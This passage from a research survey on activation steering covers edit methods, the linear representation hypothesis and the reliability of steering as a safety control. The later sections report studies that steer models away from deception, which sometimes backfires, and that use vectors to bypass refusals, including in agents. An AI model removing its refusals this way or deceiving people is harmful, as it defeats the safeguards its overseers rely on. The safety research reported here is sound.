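This is good evidence that an activation's length carries little information about these concepts. The match between whole and rescaled activations is weaker evidence. Lengths in the Llama and Qwen models typically varied by less than 10% at the layer used for steering, so rescaling hardly changed the data. Gemma 2 9B is a better test because its lengths varied by about 53%. The match held there too, although its probes were the least accurate.

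The study then compares six edits:

| Edit | Keeps the original length | Gives every token the same cosine with the steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | No | No |
| Addition, then rescaling | Yes | No |
| Addition with a strength chosen for each token | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a target cosine | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Rotation to a target cosine, then scaling | No | Yes |

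For edits that don't set the cosine for each token, the researchers adjusted the strength until the average cosine matched the target. Matching the edits by angle is much fairer than matching them by nominal strength, though it isn't the same as matching them by effect.

The next table shows the effects of rotating activations to a target cosine while either keeping their length or increasing it by 20%. Perplexity is measured on ordinary Wikipedia passages and given as a multiple of its unsteered value. Task gain is the average improvement, in percentage points, on measures such as the share of positive reviews. The angles assume the activation starts at right angles to the steering vector.

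| Target cosine | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of rotation | 6° | 17° | 30° | 44° |
| Perplexity, original length | 1.1 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 152 |
| Perplexity, 20% longer | 1.1 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 84 |
| Task gain, original length | 1.6 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Task gain, 20% longer | 0.8 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 4.8 |

Rotation methods keep the activation's length fixed to preserve text quality, but at large angles this makes the damage worse. Addition with a strength chosen for each token reaches the same angles while letting the activation grow longer, by 40% at a cosine of 0.7. At large angles, this kind of addition usually gave much lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy than rotation.

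Lengthening the activations makes large edits less harmful but hardly extends the range. With either length, the task gain peaked at a cosine of 0.5 and fell at 0.7. If we interpolate the logarithm of perplexity between the tested points, the longer activations reach a perplexity of 8.0 at a cosine of about 0.52, compared with 0.50 at the original length, or only about 1° more rotation. Rotation at the original length already gives 90% of its best task gain at a cosine of 0.3, which takes an added vector about a third as long as the activation.

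These results do not fit easily with the simplest version of the manifold explanation. In the Llama and Qwen models, an activation 20% longer than average is usually more than two standard deviations above the mean length at the last prompt token. The extra length should therefore move the activation further from the manifold, yet lengthening reduced perplexity in all 70 runs at a cosine of 0.7. The researchers attribute this to a fixed length leaving too little room for the context. Another possibility is that later layers respond badly to the edited activation, and a longer activation dilutes their response.

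Length can't be the only factor, because rescaling activations to their original length after ordinary addition made little difference. Rotating every token by a fixed angle also did far more damage at large angles than addition followed by rescaling, although both preserve length. The researchers attribute this to differences in how far each edit turns individual tokens. The first token may be an extreme case, since its activation is unusually long in Llama and Qwen models. Adding a fixed vector hardly turns such a long activation, while a fixed rotation turns it as far as any other.

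### Following a curve

If ordinary activations lie along a curve, a straight line between two groups of them passes through empty space. For example, halfway between two points a quarter of a circle apart, the straight line is 29% of the radius inside the circle. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, try to follow the curve instead:

1. They collect activations from texts with and without the behaviour.
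2. They give each activation 20 new coordinates using kernel principal component analysis. This in effect expands the activation into products of two or three of its entries and keeps the 20 combinations that vary most. A straight line in these coordinates is a curve in activation space.
3. They subtract one group's average coordinates from the other's and rescale the result to length one, which gives a direction z.
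4. At each generated token, they convert the activation to the new coordinates, add αz and convert the result back.
5. They add back the part of the original activation that the 20 coordinates don't capture.

If φ is the conversion to the new coordinates and ψ is its approximate inverse, the edit is

h ← h + ψ(φ(h) + αz) − ψ(φ(h))

Both the direction and the length of the edit depend on h, so its size varies between tokens even when α is fixed.

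To measure curvature, Raval and colleagues trained several autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code and then rebuild it. For pairs of activations, they found the path between the two codes that was shortest when decoded into activation space, then divided its decoded length by the straight-line distance between the codes. They treat ratios far above 1 as evidence of curvature, and found many of them in activations for four behaviours. But a high ratio doesn't establish curvature, because a decoder that tripled all distances would give a ratio of 3 even in a flat space.

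The evidence linking curvature to steering comes mainly from artificial data, in which two groups of points lie on a sphere whose curvature the researchers control. Curved and straight edits performed similarly at curvatures below 2. At curvatures above 10, the curved edits strayed a third as far from the data as the straight ones.

This test favours the curved edits in two ways. The researchers increased curvature by shrinking the sphere's radius from 100 to 0.5, but used strengths of up to 20 at every radius, so the straight edits became much larger relative to the data. They also converted points back using a weighted average of the training points, which can't lie far outside the data however large α is. This conversion is part of the reason the curved edits stay near the data at high strengths.

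Results in language models are mixed. The first four rows of the table show the largest increase in the probability of choosing the target answer, in percentage points. The other rows show the increase in a judge's score, out of 100, for written answers.

| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B: curved | Llama 3.2 1B: addition | Phi-3.5-mini: curved | Phi-3.5-mini: addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
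| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

The curved edits did better than addition in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in 5 and the same in one. In Phi, addition changed the choices by less than 3 points but raised the judge's scores by 61 to 90 points, so the choice test may have applied addition too weakly for a fair comparison.

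We can't tell from these results whether the usable range is wider. The choice test compares each method's best result, at whatever strength produced it, and a single-token choice wouldn't reveal a breakdown in the text. The written answers could, but the researchers report no coherence scores for them, so a higher score for rudeness may come with worse writing.

### Editing only the tokens that need it

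Another approach is to edit only the tokens whose activations lie on the wrong side of a boundary between good and bad behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* trains a classifier to find this boundary. It tests two methods that edit a token only if its activation's projection, which is its position along the steering direction, falls below the boundary.

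Target projection moves all of these tokens to the same position, which is the average for good behaviour plus α standard deviations. Mirror projection moves each token by 2α times its distance from the boundary, so α = 1 reflects it to the other side. The table gives an example with the boundary at 0, a target position of 5, and α = 1 for mirror projection.

| Projection before the edit | −4 | −0.5 | 2 |
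|---|---|---|---|
| After adding 4 | 0 | 3.5 | 6 |
| After target projection | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| After mirror projection | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the experiments, a system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3.6 27B to hide its failures or to be dismissive towards upset users, and steering had to restore honesty or compassion. The researchers tested every layer with five to seven strengths per method. The table gives each method's trait score out of 100 at its best setting within the study's 90% coherence limit, with coherence in brackets.

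| | No steering | Addition | Target projection | Mirror projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 24 (94) | 75 (89) | 77 (87) | 62 (89) |
| Llama, compassion | 25 (88) | 78 (87) | 75 (91) | 71 (95) |
| Qwen, honesty | 31 (94) | 80 (93) | 66 (92) | 54 (93) |
| Qwen, compassion | 20 (91) | 71 (95) | 77 (95) | 78 (95) |

This comparison is fairer because it applies the same coherence limit to every method. The projection methods did not consistently reach higher trait scores than addition, and they did much worse for honesty in Qwen. However, their best honesty results in both models came at the highest strengths tested, so the sweep may have stopped before their peak.

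The researchers also report that the projection methods work well over a wider range of settings. This is weaker evidence for a wider usable range, because raising the setting barely increased the size of the projection edits, whereas raising it for addition kept moving activations further.

The projection methods have a clearer advantage on unrelated tasks. When the researchers steered Llama towards compassion, MMLU accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points with addition, 4 with target projection and almost nothing with mirror projection. With honesty, it fell by about 13 points with addition, 16 with target projection and 3 with mirror projection. The researchers explain that many ordinary tokens fall below the honesty boundary in Llama, so target projection edits them unnecessarily. Mirror projection edits them too, but it barely moves tokens close to the boundary. The advantage seems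 to come mostly from leaving ordinary tokens nearly unchanged, rather than from a safer path through activation space.

This matters more in long conversations. Over ten turns of steering towards compassion, Llama's coherence declined with addition but not with either projection method. The share of repeated four-token sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% with addition but stayed stable with mirror projection. A strength that works for one answer can therefore be too high for a conversation. Selective editing may extend the range in conversations even if it doesn't for single answers.

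Dynamically scaled steering replaces the fixed boundary with a gradual one. The edit becomes

h ← h + g(h) · αv

where g(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that the method computes for each token. Raval and colleagues describe a method that learns an S-shaped function for g, based on how strongly the token's activation aligns with the target attribute.

This kind of scaling can avoid editing tokens that don't need it, but it doesn't increase the strength any one token can tolerate. It also makes nominal strengths misleading. If g averages 0.3, a setting of 10 gives an average strength of only 3, so comparing it with addition at 10 would be unfair. Finlayson and colleagues made a better comparison by testing their basin-based strengths against a tuned fixed strength, and found an advantage of only 1 to 3 percentage points.

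### Distance from the manifold or entangled concepts?

The rival explanation is that concepts are entangled, as the cylindrical representation hypothesis also assumes. Steering a model towards honesty might then disturb its arithmetic, for example, even if the activation stays on the manifold.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this idea into a steering method. If an edit moves an activation from h to x, its effect on a concept with direction f is f · (x − h). They define collateral damage as the average square of this change over all other concepts:

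damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ should describe the directions of all those concepts. Since nobody has a full list of the concepts, the researchers estimate Σ from 100,000 activations on web text. The method then treats changes as more damaging in directions where these activations are often large. For a chosen cosine with the steering vector, it keeps the activation's length fixed and looks for the position that does the least damage. If changes in all directions were equally damaging, the result would be an ordinary rotation.

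This formula and the manifold explanation lead to opposite recommendations. The table compares two edits of length 5. Ordinary activations average zero along both edit directions, with a standard deviation of 10 along one and 1 along the other.

| Standard deviation in that direction | 10 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved, in standard deviations | 0.5 | 5 |
| Collateral damage | 2,500 | 25 |

If distance from the manifold causes the harm, the edit in the first column should be safer, because it stays within the normal spread of activations. If the cause is entanglement, the second column's edit should be safer, because the model seems to use that direction less.

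Nguyen and colleagues steered four chat models away from refusal and tested them on six short benchmarks. At equal effect, their method kept accuracy up to 20% higher than addition did. But ordinary rotation did almost as well, with accuracy, averaged over all strengths, that differed from their method's by less than 0.4 percentage points in every model. Most of the advantage over addition must therefore come from something other than the damage formula.

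One possible explanation is how the researchers set the strength. For both their method and rotation, they multiplied the target cosine by the absolute value of the token's existing cosine with the steering vector. A token with a cosine of 0.1 can then move no further than −0.1, a turn of about 11°. Most edits were probably mild even at the highest setting, so we can't tell from this experiment where either method would break down.

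The near tie is also only weak evidence against entanglement. The researchers took a single step from the rotated activation towards the least damaging position, so their edits may have been close to ordinary rotations.

They also report that collateral damage predicts accuracy on each benchmark in Qwen2.5 14B, with correlations stronger than −0.9. However, the data points come from the same methods at different strengths. Stronger edits cause more of every kind of damage, so the length of the edit alone might predict accuracy just as well.

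*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* offers a more direct comparison. The researchers rotated activations to a target cosine, then pushed them sideways by about 11° without changing their length or the cosine. Perplexity rose 15% to 21% when the push was in a random direction, and 32% to 43% when it was along a direction in which activations vary a lot. If distance from the manifold were the main cause of the damage, we would expect the random pushes to do more harm.

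This favours entanglement only modestly, because there are just two sets of results for each kind of push and perplexity on a fixed passage is a poor measure of breakdown. A push along a high-variance direction might make the activation resemble one from a different text. The model would then predict the original passage badly, even if it could still write fluently about something else.

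## What the usable range says about the linear representation hypothesis

Steering results don't by themselves show how a model represents a concept, though researchers often treat them as evidence of it. Adding a vector can make a model refuse even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. If a stronger edit produces nonsense, refusal may still be a direction, because a model can break down when pushed far along one. Edits about as large as the differences between ordinary activations are better evidence of whether a concept is a direction and whether the model normally uses the direction being edited.

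### Many vectors can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering can't single out one vector, even for someone who can read and edit every activation at a layer. Their main argument uses the first-order approximation, in which an edit changes the output scores by αJv. If some other vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

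J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as well as v. Any multiple of v₀ would do, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. The theorem assumes that the later layers are smooth, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and that at least some edits change the output.

These assumptions don't guarantee that v₀ exists. J has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each entry of the activation, perhaps 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns, so every direction may have some effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect many directions to have very little effect, which is plausible but would make the vectors only nearly equivalent. J also differs between prompts, and v₀ would need to have no effect on any of them. Their second argument rewrites the network in new coordinates, which requires changing its weights, so it doesn't give a second vector for the same model.

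The main argument also applies only within the linear range. Adding v₀ makes the edit longer without making it more effective, so v + v₀ should cause breakdown at a lower strength than v. Two vectors that have the same effect at small strengths could therefore have different usable ranges.

The experiments support the theorem less well than their headline result suggests. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered a Qwen and a Llama model towards formality, politeness and humour, and scored the text by counting marker words and stylistic features. Random vectors at right angles to v, used without v, scored 96% to 102% as high as v. But a vector with no effect on the output should produce no steering when used alone. More likely, the scores hardly responded to any of these edits.

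Their comparison of output scores has a similar problem. They measured how far the scores moved when they added a perpendicular vector v₀ to v, and divided this by the distance between the scores under v and under a random vector. The ratio ranged from 0.49 to 0.90, and they take values below 1 as support. If v₀ had no effect, the ratio would be 0. The six measured ratios average 0.70, close to the 1/√2 (about 0.71) expected if all directions had equal and unrelated effects.

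There is better evidence that different vectors can do the same job. Braun's vectors from different prompt types often pointed in quite different directions but worked about equally well overall. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports a comparable result for function vectors, which are steering vectors built from the average outputs of a few attention heads on prompts with worked examples. Function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts for the same concept, so at most one of two such vectors can be the concept's single direction.

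Extra requirements might narrow the choice of steering vector. The abstract of Venkatesh and Kurapath's *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* lists statistical independence, sparsity, testing in several environments and consistency across layers.

### Do steering vectors match SAE features?

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026) directly tests whether a vector that steers a model toward a concept also represents that concept. If it does, splitting the vector into SAE features should reveal the feature for that concept. Shukla tried this with 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

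Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour, yet they were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts. Vectors from the analytical methods aligned with some features, but mostly those for formatting and syntax.

SAE features may be a poor standard for this comparison. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, cite a study by Paulo and Belrose which found that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features from different random starting points. A feature's label may also be wrong, or the SAE may split a concept across many features. Shukla's result is therefore good evidence that steering vectors and labelled SAE features differ, but it doesn't show which, if either, the model uses.

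Other ways of reading a vector can fail too. *Steerable but Not Decodable* describes function vectors that steer with over 90% accuracy but give an incoherent mix of words when passed through the model's final decoder. A small nonlinear probe recovered the information in five of ten such cases, but no decoder the researchers tried worked in the other five.

### Edits at their natural size

A more direct test sets a feature to a value it takes on ordinary text. Che and Li did this with an SAE feature that is more active when Gemma 2 2B reads the name of an unfamiliar person, film, city or song. In the usual kind of steering test, a strong edit to this feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

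They then edited only the last token of the name. Setting the feature near the top of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Setting it to the much higher value that the usual edit reaches raised the share by 12 points. So the feature can control the behaviour, but there is little sign that it does so at its ordinary values.

Natural-size edits can work, so their size alone doesn't explain this result. When Che and Li moved activations along a refusal direction to the average position for refused prompts, refusals rose by 29 points.

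Another of their tests separates a bad feature from a bad choice of layer or token. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used a common name instead of a rare alias. Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the value of the SAE feature for familiar names changed accuracy by −0.2 points, so that feature evidently lacked the information that the whole activation carried.

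A concept can have a direction even if a feature for it fails. In Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li used the difference between the mean activations for known and unknown names as a direction. Copying an activation's position along this direction from an unknown name to a known one reproduced 89% of the natural difference in how often the model declined. The reverse edit, which should have removed the behaviour, eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. A direction can therefore be nearly enough to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

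### When a vector is far larger than the natural change

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) first built a case in which an edit clearly changes a variable the model uses. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit inside the model, without changing the written text, by adding the relevant part of a difference of means at its original size.

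The model then applied the next move to the edited bit in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When the researchers kept the same edit but changed the next move, the result changed to match, which is much stronger evidence than a single changed answer.

A function vector in the same model produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, but only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the small subspace that held the bit. Someone who checked only the answers would see little difference between the two edits.

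The researchers then tested function vectors on ordinary language tasks. They gave each model ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer showed the task. They then used the vector to restore that information. The table gives each edit's effect as a share of the effect of copying the last token's activations from a correct prompt at every remaining layer.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B, present to past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, English to Spanish |
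|---|---|---|
| Vector's length ÷ natural change | 77 | 26 |
| Function vector, full length | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector, natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Correct activation copied at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Another task's vector, full length | 67% | −3% |
| Random vector, full length | 18% | −32% |

In Qwen, the vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one, so success there is very weak evidence that the direction mattered. In Llama, the direction clearly mattered. In both models, the vector worked only when it was far longer than the difference in activations between the correct and shuffled prompts.

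These results don't show that the tasks lack a linear representation, because copying the complete natural activation at that layer also failed. That activation would contain the task information in any form, linear or nonlinear. The last token's activation at that one layer was evidently not enough to determine the answer.

### Steering tied to literal labels

Shih and colleagues also tested whether function vectors carry an abstract signal for "the correct answer". They gave the model two arbitrary output labels, used the prompt to set which one stood for the correct answer, and then swapped the labels' roles. A vector for correctness should push the model towards the first label when that label stands for the correct answer, and away from it when the second label does. The next table shows the average pushes implied by their results.

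| Push towards the first label | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| When the first label is correct | −1.41 | −0.03 |
| When the second label is correct | −0.78 | 0.48 |

In Qwen, the edit favoured the second label in both cases. In Llama, it favoured the first label, but only when that label was wrong. The unedited models followed the assigned roles on 93% and 70% of pairs, so they could mostly do the task.

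This is evidence against interpreting the vectors as "give the correct answer", most clearly in Qwen. It is weaker evidence against more modest interpretations, such as "translate into Spanish", because there is no obvious reason why a translation vector would help a model choose between arbitrary labels.

### Directions that encode something else

A vector that works on ordinary questions may still represent something that only correlates with the intended concept. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that directions for correctness, safety and bias mostly reflect the probability the model assigns to each answer, summed over all the ways of wording it.

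A fixed steering vector meant to make Gemma 3 4B favour correct answers instead made it favour whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong.

For example, suppose an edit multiplies the log-odds of the correct answer by 1.5. A question that starts at +1 moves to +1.5, and one that starts at −1 moves to −1.5. On average, the vector would look like a correctness vector for any model that is usually right. This could also explain some of the reversals Tan and colleagues found on single questions. If so, reversed questions should mostly start with negative log-odds, which can be tested.

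*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* reports a similar case in three models that check arithmetic. Editing a small subspace turned wrong verdicts into right ones, but the subspace did not seem to represent truth. On new examples, a probe of it predicted the model's own verdict perfectly and the true answer no better than chance.

### Why a true direction can break down

The linear representation hypothesis is about how a model encodes concepts. The effect of an edit also depends on the later layers, which are nonlinear and were trained only on the activations that ordinary text produces.

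This example shows how an edit along a perfect direction can fail. Suppose a model stores a concept as a position c along one direction, and c stays between −1 and 1 on ordinary text. A later layer has two units. The first computes c + 1 and the second computes c − 1, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The layer's output is the first unit's output minus twice the second's, minus 1.

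| Position c | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Output | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

On ordinary text, the output equals c exactly. When c exceeds 1, the output falls and then reverses, although a probe at the earlier layer would still read c correctly. The second unit never switches on in ordinary text, so the training data can't correct its weight.

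Normalisation and plateaus can also make the response nonlinear, but neither shows how the model encodes the concept. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* likewise explains uneven results while keeping the idea that concepts are directions.

Anyone who defends the hypothesis by discounting failures at very large strengths should also discount successes at those strengths, including some of the most striking demonstrations.

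Breakdown close to the natural range is harder to dismiss as evidence against the hypothesis. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, summaries lost much of their fluency as the edit grew from 1 to 1.5 times the average gap in activations between texts with and without the trait. But even an edit of normal size can be unnatural if it adds the same vector at every token, since few texts express a concept equally strongly in every word.

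### Weak and strong versions

The weak version of the hypothesis has to hold only for many concepts, not all, and only near ordinary activations. The strong version covers every concept in every context, and can include the claim that an activation's position along a concept's direction gives the concept's intensity. A wide usable range would support that claim, because if it is true, moving an activation further along the direction should strengthen the concept.

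*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* judges the strong version of the hypothesis almost certainly false for transformers. One of its counterexamples comes from Csordás and colleagues (2024), who experimented on recurrent networks and small language models. They found "onion-like" directions, along which small and large values represented different classes rather than different amounts of the same thing. A stronger edit along such a direction changes the meaning even if everything downstream works properly.

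Other counterexamples are concepts that need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions that involve adding days or months. A single line can't put Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday while keeping the other days in order.

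A circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to describe any point on it. The finding therefore contradicts the claim that every concept is *one* direction, but not the broader idea that concepts occupy linear subspaces.

Whether the curve itself matters is a separate question. If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes about a fifth of the radius from the centre, in a region that contains no days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted smooth curves through the average activations for days, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B, and compared steering along these curves with steering in straight lines.

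The most probable answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint it sometimes went to unrelated words. On average, the straight paths were 2.8 times as far from the model's normal output probabilities as the curved ones.

Both paths end at the same activation, so this is evidence about what happens along the way, not about which behaviours steering can reach. The path matters for getting an intermediate amount of a trait, which is also the purpose of Curveball steering, but it matters less when only the final answer is needed, such as getting the model to say "Thursday".

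### A circle or seven separate states?

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between the days mean anything. They used the same kind of curve but edited Llama 3.1 8B after only two layers, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the activation for the day around the circle in equal steps and measured the response at the end of the sentence.

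The response came in steps, changing little near each day and rapidly between days. Edits at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues made theirs, gave a smoother response. The researchers suggest that activations so close to the output translate almost directly into word probabilities, so a smooth response there doesn't show that the model has a continuous concept of time.

They also measured how sensitive later layers were to small changes in and around the circle. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and these low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

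If the gaps between days have a meaning, they might represent time of day, with late Monday lying towards Tuesday. Activations did shift in that direction, but by at most 6°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Weather phrases such as "very rainy" caused similarly small shifts.

The steering results were clearer. The researchers used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and recorded the hour the model predicted. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. An edit of the same length along a separate direction for early and late changed it by one to two hours.

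When a sentence became less definite about which of two days it meant, its activation mostly moved inwards along one day's spoke, so these sentences didn't fill the gaps between spokes either. At an even split between the two days, the activation was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence clearly named one day.

In web page excerpts of 16 word pieces, activations for the same day of the week were widely scattered. But when the researchers swapped in each of the other six days, they found that the preceding text shifted the activations for all seven days in roughly the same way. After they subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

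These findings restore part of the linear picture. Each day has its own direction from the centre, distance along it reflects how strongly the text indicates that day, and context mostly adds a shared vector. The directions lie in one plane, so they can't all be at right angles to each other, but they behave more like seven overlapping directions than like one curved scale.

It isn't clear how far this extends to other concepts. Days of the week have seven separate values, so they're more likely than colour or age to form separate states. Part of the stepped pattern came from the model's scores for the day names, although a weaker pattern remained without them. Researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations that a model normally uses.

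### What would count against each version

| Version | Evidence that would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: many concepts are directions near ordinary activations | For most concepts, natural-size edits along any direction fail where copying the whole activation succeeds | Mixed: a refusal direction works at natural size, and directions for known names work partly |
| Strong: every concept is one direction, with position as intensity | One concept that needs two dimensions, or whose meaning changes with distance | Days of the week and "onion" directions |
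| Multi-dimensional: some concepts need several directions | One direction does everything that the larger subspace does | Models use circles for adding days and months |
| Curved and continuous: points along a curve have intermediate meanings | Ordinary text never reaches those points, or edits that do have no intermediate effect | Fails for days; Gupta and colleagues leave colour to later work |

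The table omits the strength at which text breaks down because all four versions of the hypothesis are compatible with early or late breakdown. Breakdown at a low strength might mean that the later layers are fragile, that the vector contains unrelated parts, or that the model represents the concept along a curve.

The weak version of the hypothesis is hard to refute, but Che and Li's comparison with copying the whole activation is a fairer test because it first checks that the chosen layer and token carry the information. Repeating it for sycophancy, honesty and the other traits that people usually steer would show how often a natural-size edit along one direction can have the same effect as copying the whole activation.

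## Relying on activation edits for safety

An activation edit can work well in an experiment and still be a poor safety control. Researchers can try many strengths and report the one that worked best, but an operator has to fix the strength in advance and leave the edit running on prompts that nobody has tested. For that, the edit needs at least five properties:

- It pushes behaviour in the intended direction on nearly every prompt, not just on average.
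- The operator knows how large an effect each strength has in the setting where the model will run.
- The text breaks down only at strengths well above the one in use.
- Side effects on other tasks and other safety behaviours stay within known limits.
- All of this still holds when the prompt, the tools or the sampling settings change.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) introduces a benchmark that requires a steering method to control the target behaviour, keep the model useful and withstand altered prompts, all at one fixed setting. This exposes failures that tests on clean prompts often miss.

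Fixed vectors are often inconsistent, since they can have the opposite of the intended effect on individual prompts. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 shifted the log-odds on almost all of them, but the answers often became incoherent or went off topic.

### Suppressing deception can increase it

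The direction of an edit's effect can also change with the edit's strength. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steered a model away from deception at every token in layers 19 to 32. The table compares two vectors for uninstructed deception, one taken from activations at the end of the prompt and the other from activations during the response. The last row for each behaviour gives the range over six random vectors.

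| Steering strength | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: prompt vector | 6.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Fabrication: response vector | 6.2 | 2.3 | 20.4 | 35.8 |
| Fabrication: random vectors | – | 4.5–7.0 | 4.1–10.5 | 3.1–11.8 |
| Omission: prompt vector | 49.7 | 25.8 | 14.0 | 23.3 |
| Omission: response vector | 49.7 | 37.4 | 55.2 | 75.4 |
| Omission: random vectors | – | 47.4–55.1 | 44.7–59.9 | 40.2–63.8 |

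At a steering strength of −0.5, both vectors reduce both kinds of deception. If an operator saw this and doubled the response vector's strength as a precaution, fabrication would rise to more than three times its unsteered level. The prompt vector is safer at −1, but the operator could not tell from the results at −0.5 which vector's effect would reverse.

### From chat to agents

Researchers usually choose steering strengths in single-turn chat, but many models now work as agents that use tools over several turns. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, independent researcher Pinto (2026) tested whether the same strength has the same effect in both settings.

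In the agent setting, Pinto placed the instruction inside a ReAct scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The tools were dummies with fixed outputs. Pinto used difference-of-means vectors either to induce refusals or to bypass them, and ran about 200 items in each setting, at five or more strengths, for eight combinations of model and edit. Pinto then fitted an S-curve to each set of results. The curve's midpoint is the strength that produces half of the full effect.

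| Model and edit | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce refusal | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
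| Starling-7B, bypass refusal (excluded) | 7.3 | 6.9 | 0.95 |
| OLMo-2-7B, induce refusal (excluded) | 16.7 | 37.1 | Not meaningful |

To reach half effect, Llama needed about a fifth more strength as an agent than in chat, while Qwen2.5-7B needed much less. Gemma needed 62% of its chat strength, and Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear shift. An operator who calibrated a refusal edit in chat would therefore apply too little to the Llama agent and more than intended to the Qwen2.5-7B agent.

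Measuring an edit's strength relative to activation length doesn't solve the problem. Pinto found that activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent setting for all five combinations tested. This makes a fixed edit larger relative to the activations, so every agent should need a weaker edit, but Llama needed a stronger one.

In nine of ten cases among the study's included curves, the edit reached half of its full effect at a strength clearly below the one that halved coherence. But a safety control needs much more than half of the full effect, which takes a stronger edit.

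Pinto reports several reasons for caution:

- Llama is the only included model that needed more strength as an agent. Under a stricter rule for leaving out high strengths, the confidence interval for its shift just includes zero.
- The rules for including a curve made upward shifts harder to observe than downward ones, so the study can't show how common each is.
- The chat prompt contained an instruction about compliance that the agent prompt lacked, so the scaffold wasn't the only difference.
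- Pinto designed an experiment that would have edited only the scaffold, but did not run it, so the cause of the shifts remains unknown.
- Before testing Gemma, Pinto registered a prediction that it would need more strength as an agent. It needed much less.

An automated research loop ran the experiments, and Pinto chose the questions and reviewed the results. The study is good evidence that an edit strength chosen in chat may not carry over to an agent, but it gives no reliable way to predict the size or direction of the shift.

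### A curve that turned upside down

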